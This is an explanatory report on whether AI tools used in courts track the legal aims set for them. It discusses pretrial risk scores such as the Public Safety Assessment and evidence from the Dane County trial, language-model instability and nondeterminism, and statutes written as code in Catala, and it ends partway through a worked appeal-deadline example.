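# Do AI systems used in courts reliably pursue the legal objectives set for them?

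## What it means for a court's AI system to pursue a legal objective

Courts now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that judges and clerks used to do unaided, such as estimating how likely a defendant is to miss trial, drafting judgments, interpreting statutes and proposing who should win. The legal objective of each task is what the law requires the decision to achieve or apply. Whether the software pursues that objective depends on how people translated it into a form a computer can use. Checking whether it does is often harder than the translation itself.

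### One bail decision, three questions

Under the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a judge must release a person facing a federal charge on their own promise or an unsecured bond, unless that will not "reasonably assure" their appearance in court or will endanger someone. In that case, the judge must look for the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure appearance and safety, such as a curfew or regular reporting. The judge can order detention only when no combination of conditions is enough, and the facts behind a finding of danger need clear and convincing evidence. The Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, a section of its criminal manual, quotes an appeals court to explain that the conditions must make appearance reasonably sure, not guarantee it.

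Lawyers determine what the law aims at by reading the statute and the cases. A court that buys software to help with a decision then has to ask whether the software's output tracks that aim, whether or not the aim is a good one. This report addresses only that question. The objection that nobody should go to jail on a forecast is about what the law should aim at, and two people who agree on what the statute says can still disagree about it.

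The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the separation of law from morality in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), arguing that a master's rights over his slaves were legal rights even though they were wicked. AI researchers draw a similar line. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the normative problem of specifying how a system should act from the technical problem of making it comply. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether a machine's output would deserve to count as law even if the machine reasoned about law flawlessly.

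### Four forms of specification

A specification is the form in which a system receives its objective. Four kinds are common, and each tends to fail differently.

To build a bail score, developers must choose a quantity to predict. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) studies one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in San Francisco and elsewhere consulted before deciding on detention. Bail law is concerned with flight and crime, but the available records show missed court dates and arrests, and a defendant may miss a date because a bus broke down. Developers therefore predict a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) uses pretrial release as its example of this practice. It also describes two further gaps. The first is that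 a decision may serve several aims while the model predicts only one. Federal bail law has at least two aims, appearance and safety, plus a preference for the mildest sufficient condition, which a forecast of either aim doesn't capture. The second gap is that the data contain outcomes only under the decision that was made, so they can't show whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

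In hand-written code, a programmer sets out the legal norm as conditions for the machine to check. Under the bail statute, for example, a defendant who wants to postpone her detention hearing can get at most five days, not counting Saturdays, Sundays and legal holidays, "except for good cause". The five-day limit is easy to code, but the exception is not, because no finite list could cover every good cause. Coan and Surden note in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025) that AI from the 1950s through the 1980s relied on expert rules of this kind, which proved brittle in cases involving exceptions, mixed situations or discretion. Hand-written code can miss the legal objective when its conditions are applied exactly as written to a case the programmer did not foresee.

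A developer can also train the system to imitate thousands of past decisions instead of writing the norm down. The system then learns how judges have decided, including their mistakes. Avery summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson as "prediction drags the past into the future". This can be a problem even when the past decisions were unbiased, because the law changes. Congress replaced the federal bail chapter in 1984, and software trained on earlier rulings would have kept applying the repealed chapter while remaining highly accurate on its training data.

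A user can also state the legal objective in a prompt, the text given to a language model (software that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). Even a prompt that includes the statute itself does not quite solve the translation problem, because the output settles whatever the prompt leaves open and seldom flags that it has done so. Coan and Surden asked two models whether the Third Amendment would stop the governor of Colorado from moving into a private house. The amendment bars the quartering of soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. GPT-4o's answer was no, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude 3 Opus's answer was yes, on a reading that covers any agent of government. Nobody had specified whether to take "soldier" literally. Both models are now old, but a more capable model would still lack that instruction. Small changes in wording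 can also push the output one way, as can text that the judge never sees, such as the standing instructions that a vendor inserts before every question.

### Scoring, drafting, proposing and deciding

How much it matters when a system misses its legal objective depends on what its output is for. Some systems give the judge a score to weigh with everything else. Others draft text. Avery recounts how Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the paragraph in his judgment. A system can also propose an outcome, usually with reasons, for a human to accept, change or reject. Finally, a system can decide the outcome, which then takes effect by itself. Coan and Surden divide this last role in two. A judge could hand over the whole question, or could have the model answer it using the judge's preferred method of interpretation.

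Birss already knew the answer, so he could check the paragraph quickly. A judge with two hundred files waiting and a proposed ruling in an unfamiliar field is much less able to check it, and if she signs every proposal, the proposals are in effect decisions. Coan and Surden expect something like this in routine matters, behind "a fig leaf of independent human judgment", so a system's label is poor evidence of its role.

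### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

Some legal norms are much easier to specify than others. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a determinate result that follows from one or more triggering facts, and gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit. A standard, such as "good cause", requires judgment to apply. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since a rule's content is set before people act and a standard's is set afterwards. Part of the lawmaking for a standard therefore remains to be done when a case arrives, and whoever writes an AI system's code or prompt may end up doing it without noticing.

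Even rules can be unclear. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with them, but that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds the core. Logic does not settle the debatable cases, because the parties disagree about whether the thing is a vehicle. Somebody has to decide whether the word covers the case, and take responsibility for that decision. A programmer who defines a vehicle as anything with a motor has decided that the rule bars electric wheelchairs.

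Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought even the core was uncertain. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller used a counterexample to insist that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working army truck as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The example suggests that a rule's purpose can unsettle its clearest application. But it does little to unsettle the rule's application to a motorist taking a shortcut through the park, and courts see far more ordinary cases like that one.

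A hard case is one in which competent lawyers disagree about the legally correct result. Philosophers disagree about whether such a result exists. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) defended the view that hard cases have right answers against critics who held that judges exercise discretion in them. Hart held that judges do exercise discretion. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs, he thought that cases in the penumbra of a rule, where its application is unclear, have reasonable compromises between conflicting interests but no uniquely correct answer.

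People who test AI systems do not have to settle whether Dworkin or Hart was right, but the disagreement affects what their results mean. If Dworkin was right, a system can get a hard case wrong, but there is no undisputed list of answers to check it against. On Hart's view, a system fails only when its answer falls outside the range of defensible outcomes. Either way, a score of 80 percent on hard cases means something quite different from 80 percent on speeding tickets.

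### Who supplies the right answer?

Any accuracy percentage needs a ground truth, the answer that testers treat as correct. Agreement with past judges' decisions measures how well a system predicts what judges will decide. Agreement with an expert answer key measures whether a result is sound in the judgment of the experts who wrote the key. Whether a ruling is upheld on appeal shows only whether higher judges found an error worth correcting, and only in cases that somebody appealed. Since appeal courts often defer to trial judges on matters of discretion, two opposite rulings on the same facts could both be upheld.

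These yardsticks can conflict in practice. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took their questions from federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed, and counted the party that won in court as the right answer. Sometimes the same model answered the same question both ways. A legal expert read pairs of these contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis, even though one answer in each pair was wrong by the court's decision. The models also agreed with each other more often than with the courts, so agreement among models cannot replace a ground truth. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may have led to similar answers, or that the shortened case summaries may have favored one side.

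The outcome of a bail decision doesn't show whether the decision was correct. The law requires only reasonable assurance that a defendant will return to court, so a release can be correct even if the defendant later absconds. When a defendant is wrongly detained, nothing that happens later can show the mistake, because the defendant had no chance to abscond.

When a clear rule plainly covers a case, all these tests will mostly give the same result, so the choice between them hardly matters. In hard cases, an accuracy figure is close to uninformative unless it is reported with the test used to measure it.

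### Adherence, stability, robustness and verification

Adherence is the share of decisions that match what the governing law requires, among cases where that requirement can be established. Courts want this property, but it is the hardest to measure, so testers often measure something easier.

Stability means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure it as the share of runs that return the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favor one party and 6 favor the other, stability is 70 percent. With two possible answers, it cannot fall below 50 percent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a stricter scale, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The same 14–6 split scores 0.16, whichever party should have won, and an even split scores zero.

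A system that always rules for the defendant is perfectly stable, but its adherence is just the share of cases that defendants ought to win. A system can also be right in 95 of every 100 cases and still be unstable, if the five errors fall on different people each time it runs.

Robustness means giving the same answer when only legally irrelevant features change, such as the wording, the order of the arguments or how likeable a party is. Software is stable but not robust if it gives the same ruling on a file in a thousand runs, then the opposite ruling in another thousand runs with the defense brief placed before the prosecution's. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as accuracy on the paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This measure seems too forgiving for courts. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right,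 the ratio stays at 1, although twenty litigants got a different result because of phrasing. A count of changed rulings would include all twenty.

Verification is checking, by proof, test or review, that a system does what its specification says. A programmer might prove that a scheduling program never lets a defendant's postponement exceed five calendar days. Even if the proof is correct, the program would misapply the bail statute, which excludes weekends and holidays from the count. An opaque model could have excellent adherence that nobody can demonstrate beyond the cases tested so far. Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees and probabilistic specifications as two levels of assurance that designers can choose between. Formal guarantees are sometimes possible for hand-written code, but language models can currently meet probabilistic specifications at best.

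Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks of general (not legal) tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A later survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), likewise treats consistency and robustness as properties that average accuracy does not measure.

### Why one question can get two answers

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the ruling is complete. Picking a token is called sampling, and the temperature setting controls how random it is. Suppose the text has reached "the motion is", with "granted" at 60 percent and "denied" at 40. At temperature 1 the software samples with those probabilities, so about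 four runs in ten deny the motion. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At 0.5, "granted" rises to about 69 percent; at 2 it falls to about 55. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) describes how candidate responses become more equally likely as temperature rises. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Each token picked also affects the probabilities of those that follow, so a "however" picked by chance in the second paragraph can change the outcome of the ruling.

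Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the element of chance, but in practice it does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. The texts differed because computers round their numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. A judge's answer could therefore vary with how many other people were using the service. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, an improved version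 of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Kolt and colleagues warn that randomness in high-stakes systems could make decisions more arbitrary and so threaten the rule of law. A court can ensure that the same file always gets the same ruling if it accepts a slower system. But the underlying odds are still 60 to 40, and rewording a brief may be enough to change the ruling.

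## Risk scores in bail decisions

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is software that adds up points for nine facts that court staff enter about an arrested person's age, charges and record. Unlike a language model, it has no randomness, so the same nine facts always give the same scores. The defendant's manner and his lawyer's writing don't affect the scores, and anyone can check the arithmetic because the points are public. Whether the tool pursues the aims of bail law therefore depends almost entirely on what its developers chose to predict.

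### What the statute requires and what the score predicts

The federal Bail Reform Act allows detention only if "no condition or combination of conditions will reasonably assure" appearance and safety (U.S. Code, *Release or detention of a defendant pending trial*). Most courts that use the PSA are state and county courts, and the PSA's scoring is the same in all of them even though their statutes vary. New York's statute, for example, covers only nonappearance, while some states direct judges to weigh nonappearance and new crime together, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

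*How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, defines the three events the tool predicts. "Failure to appear" is a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant or take a similar step. "New criminal arrest" is any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation, and "new violent criminal arrest" is an arrest for a violent offense in the same period. The tool scores the first two from 1 to 6, but for violent arrest it gives only a flag that is present or absent.

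In *Defining Flight Risk*, the legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin objects that courts lump very different behaviors into one category of nonappearance. She separates true flight, in which the defendant leaves the area to escape the case, from local nonappearance, in which he misses court but stays in town. The federal finding concerns appearance, so it covers both. But outside a list of serious charges, a federal judge can hold a detention hearing only if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee or obstruct justice, and forgetting a court date is neither. A text message may be enough for someone who forgets, but it does nothing to stop someone who plans to flee.

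The PSA's records can't show whether a defendant missed a hearing deliberately. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed hearing counts against a defendant even if he reports having been in the hospital or nobody can show that he received the summons. Staff may not use anything he tells them in an interview to calculate the score, although they can pass it on to the judge.

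The mismatch on safety is wider, because a new arrest counts if the offense carries any possible jail time, whether or not it hurt anyone or led to a conviction. The violence flag is closer to what the statute means by danger, but it is the weakest of the three predictions. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reviews an earlier study of 10,289 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who had the predicted outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The PSA's AUC was 0.64 for both missed hearings and new arrests, and 0.57 for violence.

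A judge must also make a finding about one person, but a risk score describes a group. In two New Mexico judicial districts, Severson and colleagues found that 90 percent of released defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score came to court, compared with 48.5 percent of those with the highest. The difference is large enough to be useful, but the score cannot distinguish the people in the highest-risk category who will come to court from those who won't. In the highest-risk category for new arrests, about 60 percent of defendants had no new arrest.

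The Act requires "clear and convincing" proof that no conditions will reasonably assure safety before a judge can detain a defendant as dangerous. A 40 percent arrest rate could meet that standard, because a judge could be firmly convinced that a 40 percent risk is not reasonable assurance. The Act does not specify the level of risk at which assurance stops being reasonable. On flight, courts have accepted proof by a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard that *Pretrial Detention by a Preponderance* (Lessnick, 2022) attacks.

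The gap that seems most damaging concerns conditions. The statutory question is what would happen under a curfew, regular reporting or supervision. A risk score, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain, predicts what happens if the judge does not intervene, and so cannot distinguish the people whom an intervention would help from those whom it would not. They sort defendants by what each would do with and without cash bail:

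- "Safe" defendants would have no new arrest either way.
- "Preventable" cases would be arrested again without bail but not with it.
- "Backlash" cases would be arrested again only if the judge imposed bail.
- "Hopeless" cases would be arrested again regardless.

Preventable and hopeless defendants can have identical risk scores. Bail is useful for the former and pointless for the latter.

### Scoring one defendant

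Suppose that police arrest an invented defendant, Carl Webb, aged 34, for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial for driving on a suspended license and has one old misdemeanor conviction, for which he paid a fine. Eight months ago he missed a hearing because he was in the hospital. The court issued a warrant and withdrew it a week later. His risk score uses the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The missed hearing still counts toward that score because the manual excuses only warrants that a court withdraws on the day it issues them.

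| Failure-to-appear factor | Webb | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 |
| Prior conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | One | 2 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | No | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

Three or four points convert to a score of 4 out of 6, which is Webb's score. His score could have been lower or higher without any difference in his reliability. If he had stayed healthy, he would have two points and a score of 3. If he had had two separate cases before the same judge that morning, his one absence would count as two, giving him six points and a score of 5.

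The weights are less precise than the arithmetic suggests. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) quotes a Dr. Lowenkamp as explaining that they came from odds ratios, which measure how much each factor multiplies the odds of failure. The developers rounded the weights to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places.

A judge who sees a score of 4 still has to decide what would reasonably assure that Webb returns to court. A reminder might be enough, or he might have a sister who could drive him, but neither would change the score. The score can also understate the risk. A first-time arrestee with a foreign passport, money abroad and strong reasons to flee has zero points and a score of 1, because the PSA uses only age, charges and record.

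### How a grid sets the tolerated risk

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three scores into one. But each jurisdiction must also write a local grid, called a release conditions matrix or decision-making framework, that combines the scores into a single recommendation about release conditions. Dane County, Wisconsin, uses such a framework, and the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) describes it as supporting "decisions that align with the law".

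Webb also scores 4 for new arrest, based on three points for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing. One county's grid might match two scores of 4 with a monthly check-in, while a neighboring county's might match them with cash bail. The forecast is the same in both counties, but they differ in how much risk they accept.

That tolerance can be written as a number. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets the loss from a false negative (release followed by a new arrest) at 1 and compares it with the loss from a false positive (cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again), here called L. If a defendant's risk of a new arrest is p, release has an expected loss of p, and cash bail has an expected loss of L(1 − p). Bail has the lower expected loss only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If both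 errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Recommending cash bail at a 20 percent risk implies that unnecessary bail is only a quarter as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Even for New Mexico's worst category, with its arrest rate of about 40 percent, cash bail makes sense only if L is below two thirds. This calculation also favors bail, because it assigns no loss to bail that fails to prevent an arrest.

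The grid turns the "reasonably assure" standard into a rule. Local officials choose the threshold, and a judge who follows the grid's recommendation adopts that threshold, perhaps without seeing it as a number. Some grids may also conflict with the statute. The United States Code bars federal judges from setting a financial condition that results in detention, so a federal grid that recommended cash bail for high scores would conflict with this ban whenever the defendant couldn't pay.

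### Unseen outcomes and omitted aims

The PSA was limited from the start because its developers lacked outcomes for detained defendants. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Readiness* reports that the developers could use only about 750,000 of the cases they collected, roughly half. In the rest, courts had detained the defendant or the data were incomplete. Severson and colleagues likewise had to leave out everyone who stayed in custody throughout.

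Suppose 100 defendants have the highest risk score, and a judge releases the 40 who have family in the courtroom. Twenty of those 40 miss a hearing. The recorded failure rate is 50 percent, but if the judge had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 20 percent (none of the other 60 fail) to 80 percent (all of them do). More data of the same kind would not narrow that range, because the 60 who were not released are probably different from the 40 who were.

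*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to get around this problem, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The study relied on some New York judges being much more lenient than others with similar caseloads. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They had an algorithm choose the riskiest of these to jail until the jailing rate matched a strict judge's, then compared the results with the strict judge's. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear.

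Kleinberg and colleagues named a second difficulty, "omitted payoffs". A judge may care about things that the algorithm does not predict, such as whether a likely offense would be violent, whether a defendant would lose his job if jailed, or whether detention falls more heavily on one racial group. A release that looks like a mistake by the algorithm's measure may therefore be sensible given the judge's other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and racial disparities and found that the algorithm's gains survived. They couldn't check for jobs and children, which were not in the data. Bail law requires judges to pursue some of the omitted aims, so a federal judge who gives up a little predictive accuracy to choose the least restrictive sufficient condition is following the law.

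### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial avoids some of this guesswork, and Dane County agreed to one. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases as they came in. If the last digit was even, the commissioner running the first hearing (whom the researchers usually call a judge) received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the underlying record. If the digit was odd, the commissioner decided without the printout. In both groups, the commissioner had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the county. The commissioner chose mainly between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail.

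The latest published analysis, by Ben-Michael and colleagues (*PNAS*, September 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The printout raised overall agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. When the recommendation was cash bail, commissioners gave signature bonds in 195 of 344 cases (57 percent) without the printout and in 162 of 335 (48 percent) with it.

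Unnecessary cash bail can't be observed directly, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, but the change in its rate can be calculated from court records. Let N be the share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of them gets either a signature bond (a correct release) or cash bail (a false positive), so the share of false positives equals N minus the share of correct releases. Because the case numbers split defendants essentially at random, N is the same in both groups apart from chance, and it cancels when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's. Any rise in correct releases, which can be counted in court records, therefore means an equal fall in false positives.

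The 2020 counts from Imai and colleagues, based on a slightly earlier version of the data, illustrate the method. Without the printout, 211 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and committed a new offense, and 494 got a signature bond and committed no new offense. With the printout, the figures were 202 and 503 out of 948. False negatives fell by about 1.1 percentage points and false positives by 0.7, differences that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in the 2025 analysis.

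They then estimated what would have happened if the recommendations had taken effect by themselves. No group in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only upper and lower bounds, but these were tight enough to show that the recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions. The scores may not be the cause, because the grid that turned them into recommendations was harsher than the commissioners. Among cases without the printout, it recommended cash bail 36 percent of the time, while commissioners imposed it 25 percent of the time. A milder grid using the same scores would have produced fewer false positives. Commissioners did better than the recommendations alone whenever an unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and the recommendations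 were not shown to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs.

The trial's final report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found new criminal activity in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either. But among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the share who got signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 percent. More of these defendants therefore had to find cash, with no measurable improvement in public safety.

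Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the null result in this large trial. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with different failure-to-appear scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. If so, a score of 6 means something different there than in New Mexico. The other, which is another instance of the gap about conditions, is that bail itself has little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail, and that the other 95 percent would do the same thing either way. In that case, even a perfect forecast of missed hearings could not have improved outcomes much, because the bail decision had so little effect on them.

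None of this directly measures adherence to bail law. The *PNAS* analysis counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if he would also have been arrested again on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the defendant would be arrested again either way, cash bail does not provide the assurance that the federal wording calls for.

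### When judges override the score

The usual safeguard is that a judge can override the algorithm's recommendation, but the best evidence suggests that most judges do this poorly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant information that it lacked, and they reacted less to dramatic events.

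This result and the one from Dane County, where the commissioners did better than the recommendations alone, can both be right, because the courts and the algorithms were different. Also, much of the commissioners' advantage came from being more lenient than the grid, which doesn't require skill at spotting the right exceptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether commissioners overrode the PSA correctly more often when they could see it, and found no clear sign that they did.

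Defenders of risk scores answer most of the criticism so far well by pointing out that judges without a score also use proxies, often worse ones. In Kleinberg and colleagues' data, New York judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. Severson and colleagues cite research in which assessment tools predicted reoffending consistently better than professional judgment did. A second trial, in four Utah counties and described in Imai and colleagues' 2026 paper, shows how judges can decide without a score. Utah judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, working from the charges, an officer's statement of a paragraph or two and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. In the group without the PSA, 52.7 percent of all cases ended in cash bail although the PSA recommendation was release without it.

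The reply seems right about forecasting, but it gives less support to the claim that the score pursues the legal objective, because a more accurate score would still be predicting missed hearings. A judge who hears the defendant can at least find out about the hospital. The scoring manual depends on this, since it leaves excuses for staff to raise with the judge. In Utah, however, neither the defendant nor his lawyer had any say before the first decision, so a score like Webb's would probably have gone uncorrected.

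### Use in 2025 and 2026, and the contrast with COMPAS

The PSA has continued to spread despite the disappointing trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists statewide use in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, along with many counties and cities elsewhere. Sixteen counties on the list adopted it in 2025, thirteen of them in New Mexico, and three more in 2026. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts used it, and Severson and colleagues recommended keeping it as one input among several, with clearer warnings about how uncertain the violence predictions are. Dane County is still on the list. Its commissioners may consult the scores but need not follow them, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

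The developer of COMPAS, the risk tool at the center of a long dispute about racial bias, built it partly to help corrections departments decide on supervision and treatment, and it scores a person's needs as well as the risk of reoffending. Judges came to see those scores at sentencing, where the law also has aims, such as punishment, that a forecast of reoffending doesn't measure. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores. He argued that this violated due process, in part because the company kept its formula secret and the scores described groups rather than individuals. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the practice with restrictions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or make them the determining factor in the sentence. Presentence reports that contain the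 scores must also carry written cautions, including that the formula is a trade secret, that the scores rest on group data and that the tool was intended for corrections departments, not sentencing judges.

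## Court rules and statutes written as computer code

Bail scores predict a proxy for the outcome that matters under the law, but some legal rules need no proxy because they are already calculations. Rules on taxes, family benefits and filing deadlines use a few facts to determine an amount or a date, so a programmer can write the rule itself as code. This is the most exact form of specification, and computer scientists have been trying it on real statutes for forty years.

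### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated parts of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which each rule consists of a conclusion and its conditions. The Act suited the experiment because it mostly defines who is a citizen. To find out whether someone is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of its conditions, such as birth in the United Kingdom to a parent who was settled there.

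The 1986 logic program of the British Nationality Act had trouble with the Act's rule on abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, but this presumption has to be withdrawn if the mother is found and is a tourist. Statutes contain many general rules with exceptions like this one. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* describes the program as a proof of concept. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) write in *Catala* that the approach never took hold in the large organizations that run legal software.

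Catala is a programming language for statutes that was designed with lawyers and built around exceptions. It uses no training data, but Liane Huttner, a lawyer on the project, says in Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* that it fits the definition of AI in the European Commission's proposed legislation.

The main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers the sale of a home. Its first paragraph exempts the gain from tax if the seller owned the home and lived in it for periods adding up to two of the last five years. The next paragraph caps the exempt gain at $250,000. A later one raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another denies the exemption to anyone who used it on a different sale in the past two years. A reader who applies only the first paragraph may therefore get the wrong answer.

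A Catala file reproduces each paragraph of the statute, in order, with its code directly below. For each value, such as the cap, the software collects the general rule and all its exceptions. It takes the value from the general rule if no exception applies, and from the exception if exactly one does. If two apply and the code does not rank them, the program stops with an error, which means either the programmer made a mistake or the statute contradicts itself.

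Writing the code also forces people to settle what the statute leaves implicit. To code the "2 years" in section 121, the programmer has to know that a tax regulation counts a year as 365 days for this purpose, so the test is 730 days. The code must also allow the seller to have owned the home in some years and lived in it in others. Merigoux and colleagues found that French agencies tend to separate the legal work from the programming. Lawyers write an explanation of the statute, and programmers code from that explanation, often without opening the statute. The programmers then spend hours on the phone clearing up what the explanation meant. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. Coding about the first 15 percent of section 121 this way took four two-hour sessions.

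It is less clear how well lawyers can check such code. Merigoux and colleagues gave the opening of section 121 to 18 French law students who had never programmed. The researchers had planted a bug in the code by reversing a comparison from "at most" to "at least". After ten minutes of reading and fifteen of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of those seven had missed the bug. The researchers call the results very encouraging after a two-hour course, and they expect lawyers who know American tax law to do better.

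The lawyers' work would also be wasted if the compiler, the program that turns Catala into an ordinary programming language, changed the code's meaning. The team used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the most delicate step, converting rules with exceptions into ordinary instructions, preserves meaning. The proof covers a simplified version of the language. The working compiler performs this step with about 100 lines of separately written code, which the team compared side by side with the proved version. The documentation in OCaml's *catala* still refers to a "partial certification".

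### Encoding French benefits

The team then encoded all of the French family benefits rules, which span 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their program and the government's online simulator gave the same results on test cases. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code and found a mistake. The simulator's programmers had missed that the income cap does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. Presumably none of the test cases had involved such a family. The programmers corrected the mistake after the team told them about it.

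Housing benefits were a larger job, but the work still took little time for a national benefit. Merigoux (2022) reports 106 pages of statutes and regulations, 7,000 lines of code, 50 hours of joint work by a lawyer and a programmer, and another 120 hours of legal research and other programming.

Official use has not gone beyond trials. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (March 2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with the national family benefits fund and one with the tax administration. Neither body is a court, but courts hear disputes about their decisions.

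### An appeal deadline in code

Suppose an invented court has three rules. An appeal is due in 30 days. If the last day is a holiday, the next working day counts. A judge may extend the time for good cause. The first two are easy to write in Catala's manner, with each rule above its translation:

```
# Rule 1. An appeal is due 30 days after the judgment.
last_day = judgment_date + 30 days
deadline = last_day

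# Rule 2. If the last day is a holiday, the next working day counts.
exception to Rule 1, if last_day is in court_holidays:
    deadline = first working day after last_day
```

For a judgment on Wednesday, November 25, 2026, the last day is Friday, December 25. That date is on the court's list of holidays, so the exception applies. The next two days are a weekend, so the program returns Monday, December 28.

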